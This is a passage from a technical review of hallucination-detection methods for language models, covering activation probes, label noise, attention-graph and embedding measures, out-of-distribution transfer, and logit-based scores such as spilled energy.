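### Abstaining when a token is flagged

A probe scores each token as the model writes it, so a program can stop an answer before the user sees an error. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When a token scored above 0.5, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

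With the probe, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, a drop of roughly 83%, and right answers fell from about 21 to 10, a drop of roughly 55%.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A probe also cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. With the probe, the share of Qwen2.5 7B's attempted answers that were right rose from 5.5% to 11.3%, so most of the answers that passed the check were still wrong.

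### Errors in the labels

The classifiers are trained and scored on labels from Claude, which makes mistakes. Obeso and colleagues asked a person to check 50 randomly chosen items without seeing Claude's labels, and the person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only items Claude had picked out, so it cannot reveal hallucinations Claude missed.

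To measure those, they had a model reword Wikipedia passages and plant known errors in them, such as changed dates and numbers. The annotator found 729 of 904 planted errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Details from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what models invent on their own, so the annotator may do worse on real answers.

The two kinds of mistake affect training differently. The annotator correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, so the 175 misses were passages it never marked as items. Training treats these passages as ordinary text, which has a tenth of the weight, so giving them high scores adds little to a probe's loss. A correct item that the annotator wrongly flags has full weight and pushes the probe towards a false alarm.

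If these false flags were random, they would do limited harm to the ranking. A probe would learn to give clearly correct items a score of about 0.16 instead of 0, but hallucinated items would still score higher. Systematic mistakes are worse because the probe can learn them. For example, the annotator may often fail to confirm true but obscure details, and since "insufficient information" counts as hallucinated, a probe trained on these labels may partly detect obscurity.

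Wrong labels also distort the measured AUC. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 items are hallucinated and the annotator flags all of them, but also wrongly flags 15.8% of the other 800, or 126 items. A flawless detector would give those 126 items low scores, which the test would count as misses, so its measured AUC would be about 0.81. The best probes scored around 0.90, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for the real test. The annotator may wrongly flag fewer items, hallucinations may be more common, or the probes may predict some of the annotator's mistakes, which would inflate their AUC.

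Obeso and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, label 224 of the answers. The AUC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.941 against Opus's labels and 0.933 against Sonnet's, so the probes have not simply learned Sonnet's peculiarities. But the two annotators come from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes, so a larger set of human labels would be a better test.

### Why a detector needs examples of errors

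In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector could learn from correct statements alone, because these are much easier to collect than labelled errors.

Their model starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of them, K, is the real world, but the detector does not know which. A language model outputs a set of statements, G, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step the detector receives one more true statement, and it eventually receives all of them. It can also look up whether a given statement is true in a given world, and whether the language model outputs it. It then guesses whether the language model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

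The first theorem is that such a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if some procedure can identify, in the same sense, which world is real. Few lists allow this, and Dana Angluin established which ones in 1980.

For example, suppose that only statement 1 is true in world 1, only statements 1 and 2 are true in world 2, and so on, and that every statement is true in one further world. The language model outputs every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except that one. If the detector receives statement 1 over and over, it must eventually report that the model hallucinates, because it may be in world 1. Then statement 2 arrives and repeats until the detector reports a hallucination again, because it may be in world 2. If this continues forever, every statement is true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector was wrong infinitely often. The detector receives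 only true statements, so it cannot distinguish a false statement from a true one that has not appeared yet.

(The example in the paper itself does not work. Each world there contains the multiples of one number, and Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for this list. But the smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.)

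The second theorem states that a detector exists for every list of worlds if it receives all statements, true and false, with correct labels. In the proof, the detector checks whether the language model outputs any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false outputs will eventually appear with its label. This procedure is a lookup in a growing list of known errors, much like the lists of invented package names, so the detector never has to recognise an unlabelled error.

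The results therefore support collecting labelled errors, but they do not show that a probe trained on those errors will work. They assume perfect labels, do not account for prompts, and put no limit on how many examples the detector needs. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy labels and the number of examples as open questions. The detector also decides only whether a model ever hallucinates, which is already known for current models, while users need to know which of its statements are false.

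The first theorem rules out a guarantee that detection without labelled errors will eventually give perfect verdicts in every possible case, but such detection can still be useful in practice. Semantic entropy, for example, computes its score without labelled errors and separates many wrong answers from right ones.

### What activations add to the output

A probe's high AUC may come from information that is also available without the activations, such as the difficulty of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing a probe with classifiers that use only features of the prompt. Across all questions, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting correct answers, but on one group of obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences are within the normal variation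 between test runs.

According to the study, one reason to expect this result is that a model's activations must encode whether it will answer or refuse. They need not encode whether the answer is correct, because that depends on the world. This contradicts Azaria and Mitchell's argument that a model needs to represent a statement as false in order to continue the text. Their argument is plausible for well-known falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, but weaker for an error that the model learned as fact.

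A study with a simpler baseline found a much larger advantage for activations. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) builds a simple probe from 50 questions. The probe's weights w are the average activations for right answers minus those for wrong answers. The study tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, choosing the option with the highest probe score was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option with the most probable text. For detecting single wrong answers, the probe had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for probability.

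Armstrong and colleagues mainly compared their method with the probability of the text alone, so part of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. An ordinary probe trained on the same 50 questions did about as well as their method, and using 100 questions brought no improvement.

The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, at 38 to 52 percentage points. The most probable answer to its questions is often a popular falsehood, and Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi found that models tend to give stable wrong answers to them. Activations may therefore be especially useful for detecting some of the errors that resampling misses. However, a direction computed from TruthfulQA's answers might also reflect differences in how its true and false options are worded.

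In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a much broader baseline that combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between samples. They then added activations and measured how much the AUC rose. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about cybersecurity.

In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or a software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. Activations raised the AUC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, because a classifier given only Qwen's catalogue numbers already had an AUC of 0.98. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so this classifier could partly rely on memorising them.

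On multiple-choice questions, adding activations to the baseline raised AUC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. When Li, Ma and Wang included the full text of Llama's responses in the baseline, the gain was 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). Activations therefore contain some information that the baseline lacks, but much less than a probe's AUC alone would suggest. A probe can still require less compute, because it uses only one sample per question and the baseline uses several.

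Activations can also be useful for tasks other than detection. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model did in its written answers, especially for less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The linear model may have combined related information into a new estimate, so the result does not show that the language model had the right figure and failed to report it.

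Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with separate measures of uncertainty and with the model's judgement of its own text, but not with a combined baseline like Li, Ma and Wang's. The Obeso probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, so much of what they detect does not depend on the generator's uncertainty. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text would show how much of the 0.90 score comes from the activations.

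## Whether different types leave different internal signatures

A probe that separates wrong answers from right ones detects errors in general. A probe could identify the type of error only if activations also differed between types, much as failed lookups differ between a swapped author and an invented identifier. Knowing the type would help in choosing a remedy. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source, but if it gives the right answer under another prompt, a better prompt may be enough.

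Most studies compare each type of error with correct text, which is limited evidence that different types leave different internal signatures. For example, one probe might separate false arithmetic from correct text and another might separate wrong names from correct text, but both may be responding to the same general sign of error. Each would then also flag the other's errors. A proper test checks whether a classifier can tell the two kinds of error apart on examples it wasn't trained on.

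### Errors with and without the knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort errors by whether the model can produce the right answer. They had Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answer each question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers matched the reference, they counted the model as having the knowledge. If none did, they counted it as lacking the knowledge. On TriviaQA, Llama had the knowledge for 66% of the questions and lacked it for 31%. Simhi and colleagues set aside the other 3%.

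They then looked for errors on questions the model had answered correctly six times. They put new text before the question, such as an instruction to be accurate, a request in the voice of a shy user, or a story about two students with typing mistakes in it. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Such errors, made despite knowing the answer, occurred on 4 to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and on 7 to 14% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They resemble the errors that Kim and colleagues could correct by rephrasing the question.

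Six wrong answers do not prove that a model lacks a fact, so Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting with steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers:

new activations = old activations + 5 × (average for correct answers − average for errors).

They applied this to 48 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should mainly help where the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA questions held out for testing, it corrected 13 to 21% of the errors the model made despite having the knowledge and 5 to 7% of those it made without it. On Natural Questions the gap was sometimes small. With Gemma and the story about the students, for example, the figures were 7% and 5%.

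This supports the sorting on average. However, errors despite knowledge appeared only after a change of prompt, so steering may have corrected some of them partly by undoing the effect of that change. Steering also left about four in five of these errors uncorrected on TriviaQA, so a single error's failure to respond to steering is weak evidence of its type.

### Adding certainty

Simhi and colleagues add a second axis, how certain the model is of its wrong answer. The two axes give four types.

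| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Error despite knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Error without knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer still counted as certain. The share depends heavily on the measure. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 40% by token probability and 20% by semantic entropy.

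The certain errors also recur more across prompts. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by token probability and compared Mistral's certain errors under pairs of prompts. The average Jaccard index was 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random sets of its errors of the same size.

The probe experiments covered only part of this scheme. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the 15th layer to distinguish correct answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer. They used 70% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. A probe trained under one prompt setting lost less than 5% of its performance when tested under another, so the signal is not tied to one style of prompt. Some of the transfer may come from questions that appear in both settings, because the sets of errors overlap (Jaccard index 0.29 to 0.47).

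These probes separate one type of error from correct text. The study does not test whether a probe can distinguish errors a model makes despite knowing the answer from errors it makes without knowing it, which a fingerprint of either type would require.

Errors that a model makes with high certainty do not have a separate signature. Simhi and colleagues compared several methods that withhold suspicious answers. Those based on uncertainty did much worse on high-certainty errors than on errors overall, while an ordinary probe did only slightly worse. Training a probe with a larger share of high-certainty errors improved its results on them a little. The probe is useful because it catches both high- and low-certainty errors, but this also means its score does not distinguish between them. Certainty can be measured separately, using the token probabilities.

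### Attention as a graph

Other researchers look for types of hallucination in a model's attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Each attention head's weights form a graph with the tokens as nodes and the weights as edges, and a few numbers called eigenvalues can summarise its shape.

These eigenvalues usually come from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each token's total connection weight on the diagonal and the negative of the weight between each pair of tokens elsewhere. For example, if three tokens are all connected to each other with weight 1 in both directions, the eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. Removing one connection leaves a chain, with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. Removing a second isolates one token, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0 and 2. The second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, falls from 3 to 1 to 0 as connections are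 removed.

LapEigvals, a detector that Binkowski and colleagues published in 2025, trains a probe on Laplacian eigenvalues from the raw attention weights. In a model that writes from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the Laplacian matrix has only zeros on one side of its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are therefore its diagonal entries, each of which is a token's total weight minus its attention to itself. These values are easy to compute but do not record which other token received the attention.

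LapEigvals detects whether an answer is hallucinated but does not distinguish between types of hallucination. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, criticise it on theoretical grounds. They did not run it, because a fair test would have required reproducing its whole training procedure, so their experiments provide no evidence about its accuracy on unseen answers.

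### Logical, substitution and semantic errors

*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) compares several types of error. For each layer, Noël combines the attention heads into a graph that connects the tokens, and makes it symmetric by averaging the attention weights in both directions between each pair of tokens. Noël then treats the activations as a signal on this graph. The signal is smooth when strongly connected tokens have similar activations, and more of its energy is at high frequencies when their activations differ sharply. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the energy is spread over all frequencies.

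For each type, the table shows the clearest reported difference in the last layer of three small models from the GPT-2 family. The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values.

| Type of error | Measure | Correct text | Text with the error | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical, such as "Two plus two equals seven" | Share of energy in high frequencies | 0.12–0.14 | 0.20–0.22 | 1.05–1.20 |
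| Substitution, such as a wrong name | Spectral entropy | 0.70–0.72 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Semantic | Fiedler value | about 0.77 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.3–0.6 |

Logical errors differed most from correct text, and substitutions differed less. Semantic errors looked almost the same as correct text on every measure except the Fiedler value. Each comparison is with correct text, and each row uses a different measure, so the table does not show that a classifier could tell the three types apart.

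The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile with the other figures. In the smallest model, semantic errors raised the Fiedler value from 0.76 to 0.79, and correct text varied by only 0.01. If the erroneous text varied by the same amount, the effect size would be about 3, but Noël reports 0.34. The averages for correct text also come from only three runs per model. The logical examples are ready-made false sentences rather than a model's own errors, a difference that mattered in Azaria and Mitchell's tests.

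The pattern for semantic errors reversed in newer models. In Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, semantic errors lowered the Fiedler value, from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen. They also raised spectral entropy, with an effect size of 1.55 in Phi-3 Mini, larger than any in the table. A fingerprint of semantic errors based on GPT-2 would therefore have the wrong sign in these models.

Noël also built a detector that flags text when its Fiedler value is unusually high. It classified 71 of 80 samples correctly (88.75%), compared with 75% for a method based on token probabilities. Because 30 of the samples were hallucinated, labelling every sample as correct would have scored 62.5%. The detector does not identify the type of error. It uses a separate threshold for each subject area, and Noël does not specify which data these thresholds were tuned on, so the 88.75% may not reflect performance on unseen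 data.

### What symmetric measures leave out

Dahlem and colleagues prove that a large class of attention measures cannot detect the direction in which information flows. Their simplest example uses two attention matrices for a pair of tokens, one in which the second token attends to the first and one in which the first attends to the second.

| | First matrix | Reversed matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 0) |
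| Singular values | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Average of the two directions | (0, ½) and (½, 0) | (0, ½) and (½, 0) |

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches the vectors it acts on. Reversing all the connections changes neither these values nor the average of the two directions, so any score computed only from these quantities must be the same for the original and reversed matrices. Dahlem and colleagues apply this result to LapEigvals and parts of two other detectors. It also applies to Noël's measures, because they begin by averaging the two directions.

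The theorem is correct, but it matters less for models that write from left to right. Their tokens can attend only backwards, so the reversed matrix never occurs. One can recover the original weights from the averaged ones by deleting everything above the diagonal and doubling everything below it. For these models, the measures lose information mainly by reducing thousands of weights to a few eigenvalues. The theorem matters more for models such as BERT, in which tokens attend in both directions.

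The experiments suggest that the missing information adds little. Dahlem and colleagues measured how far each attention matrix is from being symmetric. This asymmetry score is also the same for a matrix and its reverse, but it isolates the part that averaging removes. Its AUC was only 0.53 to 0.63 in most of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Adding it to symmetric measures clearly improved detection in five combinations, but the average gain was 0.012.

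Their findings on symmetric measures, such as conductance, are more relevant to types of error. If the tokens are divided into two groups, some share of the attention crosses between them, and conductance is the lowest share that any division gives. It is low when attention forms a bottleneck and high when attention spreads widely. On HaluEval, a general benchmark, 47.5% of hallucinated answers fell in the third of answers with the lowest conductance. On the medical benchmark MedHallu, 45.1% fell in the third with the highest. On TruthfulQA, the hallucinated answers were spread evenly across the thirds.

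Dahlem and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of failure, bottlenecked and diffuse attention. But the benchmarks label answers only as hallucinated or correct, so there is no independent check on which way an individual answer failed. Each comparison is again between errors and correct text within a single benchmark. The two groups of errors also differ in subject and length, and either difference could affect attention.

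Answer length is a serious confound on these benchmarks. On HaluEval, hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and length alone detects them with an AUC of 0.96. Many attention measures also change with length. When Dahlem and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, AUCs fell by up to 0.28, though conductance and related measures still reached 0.62 to 0.84. Noël does not report controlling for length.

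Even the adjusted scores do not measure how well a finished detector would work. Dahlem and colleagues scored conductance on a held-out 30% of the data, but used the labels of those same answers to decide whether high or low values should count as suspicious. They estimate that a user would need 50 to 100 labelled examples to make that choice for a new kind of task. The models also read answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of writing their own.

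### A scheme based on embedding clusters

Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, starts from three types of error that should each leave a different pattern in token embeddings. A token's embedding is a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and the embeddings of related words tend to form clusters. Korun later wrote prompts meant to trigger each type of error.

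| Type | Supposed cause | Expected pattern | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre drift | Too little context | Small values, weak ties to all clusters | "The" |
| Wrong well | The model settles on the wrong meaning | Strong ties to one cluster | "The bank announced record levels of" |
| Coverage gap | The topic was absent from training | Close to no cluster | "Applying Khovanov homology to categorified quantum groups" |

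The first paper examined the static embeddings of 11 small models, including BERT and GPT-2, but did not test any of this on hallucinations. A static embedding is the vector a model stores for each token before it processes any context. The word "baseball" has the same static embedding whether it is the right answer or the wrong one, so these embeddings alone cannot show whether a statement is false.

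Korun instead checked three conditions that the scheme needs: tokens form clusters, opposites such as "hot" and "cold" lie along a common axis within a cluster, and an embedding's size varies along a curve with the word's rarity. The first two held in all 11 models and the third in nine. The evidence for clusters is weaker than this suggests, because the clustering program assigns each token to a nearby cluster centre. Tokens will therefore be closer to their own centre than to the average of the others even in data without real clusters. When Korun compared tokens with one another instead of with the centres, the result was weaker and often not statistically significant.

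*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), Korun's first test on generated text, compares the types. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, continued 15 prompts of each type for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times. The clusters and thresholds came from other material, so the test used unseen text.

The sorting failed. On average, 29.5% of tokens landed in the zone for their type with static embeddings, and 18.5% did with last-layer activations. Guessing among three zones would give 33%. Many tokens fell in no zone, which lowers both figures, but even among tokens that landed in a zone, only about 35% were in the right one.

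A more stable difference was that static embeddings had larger values after coverage-gap prompts than after wrong-well prompts, which was statistically significant in 18 of 20 runs. Korun attributes this to rarer vocabulary. That is a simpler explanation than a failure inside the model, because a prompt about quantum groups will lead to technical words whether the continuation is true or false. The study could not distinguish centre drift from wrong wells. It also assigns types by prompt and does not check whether each continuation was false.

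The next paper, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), rescales the activations so that no direction dominates, and doubles the number of prompts to 30 per type. With these changes, ties to the nearest cluster were strongest for wrong wells (0.180), weaker for centre drift (0.172) and weakest for coverage gaps (0.168), as the scheme predicts. But the differences were small. Wrong wells differed significantly from coverage gaps in only 8 of 20 runs, and from centre drift in only 3.

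An earlier result from the same work shows that such findings can be misleading. With the original 15 prompts per type, a different measure separated centre drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs, but with 30 prompts it did so in only one. The original 20 runs all used the same prompts, so they showed that the result did not depend on random sampling, but not that it would hold for other prompts. The surviving difference between wrong wells and coverage gaps also needs testing on new prompts, because Korun has so far found it only on the enlarged set.

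## Whether a detector works on new tasks and other models

Most detectors, like Korun's result, still need testing on material that wasn't used to develop them. A company that trains a probe on trivia questions can't control what its users ask, and it may replace the generator within months. Researchers call a test out of distribution if its tasks, data or models differ from those used in training. Detectors have often failed such tests when the task changed, but they have usually done better on text from a new model.

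### A high score from the task alone

RAGTruth, a benchmark that Niu and colleagues published in 2024, contains 17,790 responses from six models. Each prompt included a source, and human annotators marked the parts of each response that the source did not support. The models had three tasks: answering a question from given passages, summarising a news article, and describing a business from a structured record of its address, facilities and reviews.

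ReDeEP, a detector that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, had some of the best results on RAGTruth. It measures how much attention certain heads give to the source and how strongly the feed-forward layers, which add knowledge from training, change the model's predictions. The hallucination score rises when attention to the source is low or the change in predictions is large.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares ReDeEP with a rule that flags every description of a business and nothing else, without examining the response itself. On responses from Llama 2 7B, the rule had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP and 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA.

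Flagging every response works because Llama 2 7B hallucinated in most of its business descriptions. The test set has 150 responses per task. The counts below follow from the published precision of a classifier that flagged every response.

| Task | Hallucinated | Correct | ReDeEP's AUC within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 123 | 27 | 0.40 |
| Answering a question | 52 | 98 | 0.64 |
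| Summarising an article | 51 | 99 | 0.58 |
| All three together | 226 | 224 | 0.73 |

Pairing each of the 226 hallucinated responses with each of the 224 correct ones gives 50,624 pairs. The rule gets a pair right when only the hallucinated response describes a business, which happens in 123 × 197 = 24,231 pairs. It gets 103 × 27 = 2,781 pairs wrong. In the other 23,612 pairs, both responses have the same score and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (24,231 + 11,806) / 50,624, or 0.71.

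Only 27% of the pairs compare two responses to the same task. ReDeEP's AUC averages about 0.55 on these pairs and about 0.80 on pairs from different tasks, so most of its overall score comes from telling the tasks apart. A detector trained on activations could easily learn to do this too, since a linear probe recognised the business descriptions perfectly from the last token's activations.

The problem arises when later researchers pool tasks with very different base rates. Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame the benchmark, because Niu and colleagues reported their results separately for each task.

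### From one dataset to another

The same study then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. Both datasets require answers that agree with a source. With activations from Llama 2 7B, a linear probe tested on SQuAD had an AUC of 0.69 when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. The other methods trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. A linear probe trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.45.

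ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD whether Dubanowska and colleagues tuned it on SQuAD or on RAGTruth, so poor transfer alone doesn't explain the low score. The tuning dataset did matter on Dolly, where ReDeEP's AUC with Llama 3 8B was 0.62 when tuned on Dolly but 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth.

Some of the near-random results may understate how well the detectors transfer. In several transfers, one classifier flagged every response and had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which suggests that the researchers computed its AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. A new dataset can push all the scores above the threshold while leaving their order partly intact, and an AUC computed from verdicts would not show this. But at least one method probably does transfer poorly. SAPLMA also flagged everything on SQuAD, and its AUC of 0.55 must come from the scores, because verdicts would have given 0.5.

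Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers define precisely what counts as a hallucination, then compare any new detector with a simple linear probe and with rules based on obvious features such as the task. They also recommend training or tuning the detector on one dataset and testing it on another, even if the method has few settings to tune. Further tests should check that the detector still works when sentences contain a negation, and that it can locate the wrong part of an answer. They expect more progress from detectors for narrow, clearly defined kinds of hallucination than from general ones, but note that their results do not prove that a general detector is impossible.

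### Directions that differ between tasks

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and an answer scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. If a model represented correctness in the same way for every task, probes trained on different tasks should find similar directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven datasets: three of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two of mathematical word problems, one of biology questions, and SQuAD. The main results use activations from the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, at the token that ends the answer.

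They compared two directions, w₁ and w₂, by their cosine similarity:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖).

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes also transferred between the factual datasets, while those for biology and mathematics worked poorly on other tasks. Across all pairs, probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

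"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so directions with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 are much more similar than chance would produce, though not similar enough for reliable transfer.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most dimensions a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, the dimensions used by the two probes overlapped by less than 15%. Different dimensions can carry the same information, so this low overlap doesn't prove that the probes rely on different information. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found such redundancy in four models that answered medical questions. In BioMistral 7B, a probe on 500 randomly chosen neurons had an AUC of 0.807,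 compared with 0.808 for the best selection.

The tests with mixed training data do not have this weakness. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. Neither the best combination they found of the six separate directions nor a more complex classifier with 16 small networks closed the gap. When the training data also included the seventh dataset, the probe did nearly as well as a specialised one. A single direction can therefore work fairly well on several tasks if the training data include examples of each.

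On a new task, a more cautious threshold can make a probe accept fewer wrong answers, but the probe also rejects many more right ones. Averaged over new tasks, a probe with the ordinary threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. A method that uses several tasks to set the threshold reduced these shares to 9% and 24%.

### Medical questions

Transfer can fail even within one field. Vankadaru and colleagues used two sets of medical exam questions and two sets of questions about biomedical research papers. For each of the four models, they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on all four datasets. The first two columns below are averages over these tests. The third gives the AUC of a probe trained and tested on all the datasets together. The last, calculated from the published error counts, gives the AUC of a rule that uses only which dataset a question came from.

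| Model | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other three | All datasets pooled | Rule that knows only the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The pooled scores make the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA look much better than they are. Both models got over 70% of the exam questions wrong but under 10% wrong in one of the research sets, so, as on RAGTruth, a probe can score fairly high just by recognising which dataset a question comes from. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B, however, clearly detected something beyond the dataset.

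Llama's probes transferred better between similar datasets. Its probe for one exam had an AUC of 0.76 on the other, close to the 0.79 of a probe trained on that other exam. Probes trained on the research questions scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on the exams. PMC-LLaMA's probes did not transfer even between the two exams (0.47 and 0.49), but they were weak even on their own exams, with AUCs of only about 0.6.

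### Scores that need no training

If trained probes depend too much on their training data, a score that needs no training might work better on new tasks and models. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) proposes one that uses only the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

Minut and colleagues borrow the idea of energy from physics, where a state with lower energy is more probable. In their account, the logits at two successive steps give two measurements of the same quantity, the energy of the text so far. The first is the logit z of the token just chosen. The second combines all the logits z′ at the next step. Spilled energy is the difference:

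spilled energy = ln Σ exp(z′) − z.

(The paper's definition contains both this sign and its opposite, but this one follows from its definitions of the two energies.) For example, if the chosen token has a logit of 20 and the combined value at the next step is 21.5, the spilled energy is 1.5. Minut and colleagues expect spilled energy to be near zero for correct tokens and larger for wrong ones.

Ordinary training does not make the two measurements agree, because adding 3 to every logit at one step changes the spilled energy but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A gap between them is therefore not in itself an error, and the evidence for the score has to come from experiments. The score also requires raw logits. If a company releases only log-probabilities, the first term is always zero and the score reduces to ordinary token probability.

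Minut and colleagues tested the score on nine datasets and compared it with probes that Orgad and colleagues published in 2025. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3 8B on some of the datasets. The last column shows the average AUC of the probes trained on each of the other eight datasets.

| Dataset | Spilled energy | Probe trained on this dataset | Probes trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
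| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Average of all nine | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Minut and colleagues report an average of 0.64 for the probes, but this includes each probe's result on its own dataset. Without those results, the average is 0.61, so spilled energy's advantage on new data is slightly larger than they report. Spilled energy worked best on factual questions, where it outperformed probes trained on the same data. It was close to guessing on film reviews and pronouns, so it is not a general detector either.

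The score also depends on finding the exact tokens that contain the answer. Restricting it to these tokens raised the average AUC by 0.24. Outside the answer, it produces false alarms on punctuation and at the start of sentences, where many continuations are plausible. Yeh and colleagues found the same weakness in token probabilities. Minut and colleagues locate the answer by prompting the model for a brief one, which is harder for a long text with dozens of claims. When an answer has several tokens, they use the lowest value, a rule they chose after comparing the options on the same benchmarks.

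*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It combines the average and highest entropy in an answer and compares them with a reference distribution, so that scores from different models and tasks are on the same scale. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten generators, the method did about as well as methods that draw several samples. Like the tests of spilled energy, these mainly cover questions with a specific answer.

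### Long answers, short answers and mathematics

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained to flag invented names, dates and citations transferred much better than earlier results suggest. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes trained only on long answers had an AUC on TriviaQA less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on TriviaQA. Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and training on more trivia questions did not close the gap.

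One likely reason is that long answers contain more varied material. A trivia answer is usually a single name or date, while a long answer also contains details that depend on earlier sentences, numbers within explanations, and many correct items surrounded by errors. Easily collected labels from quiz questions therefore cannot fully replace labelled long text.

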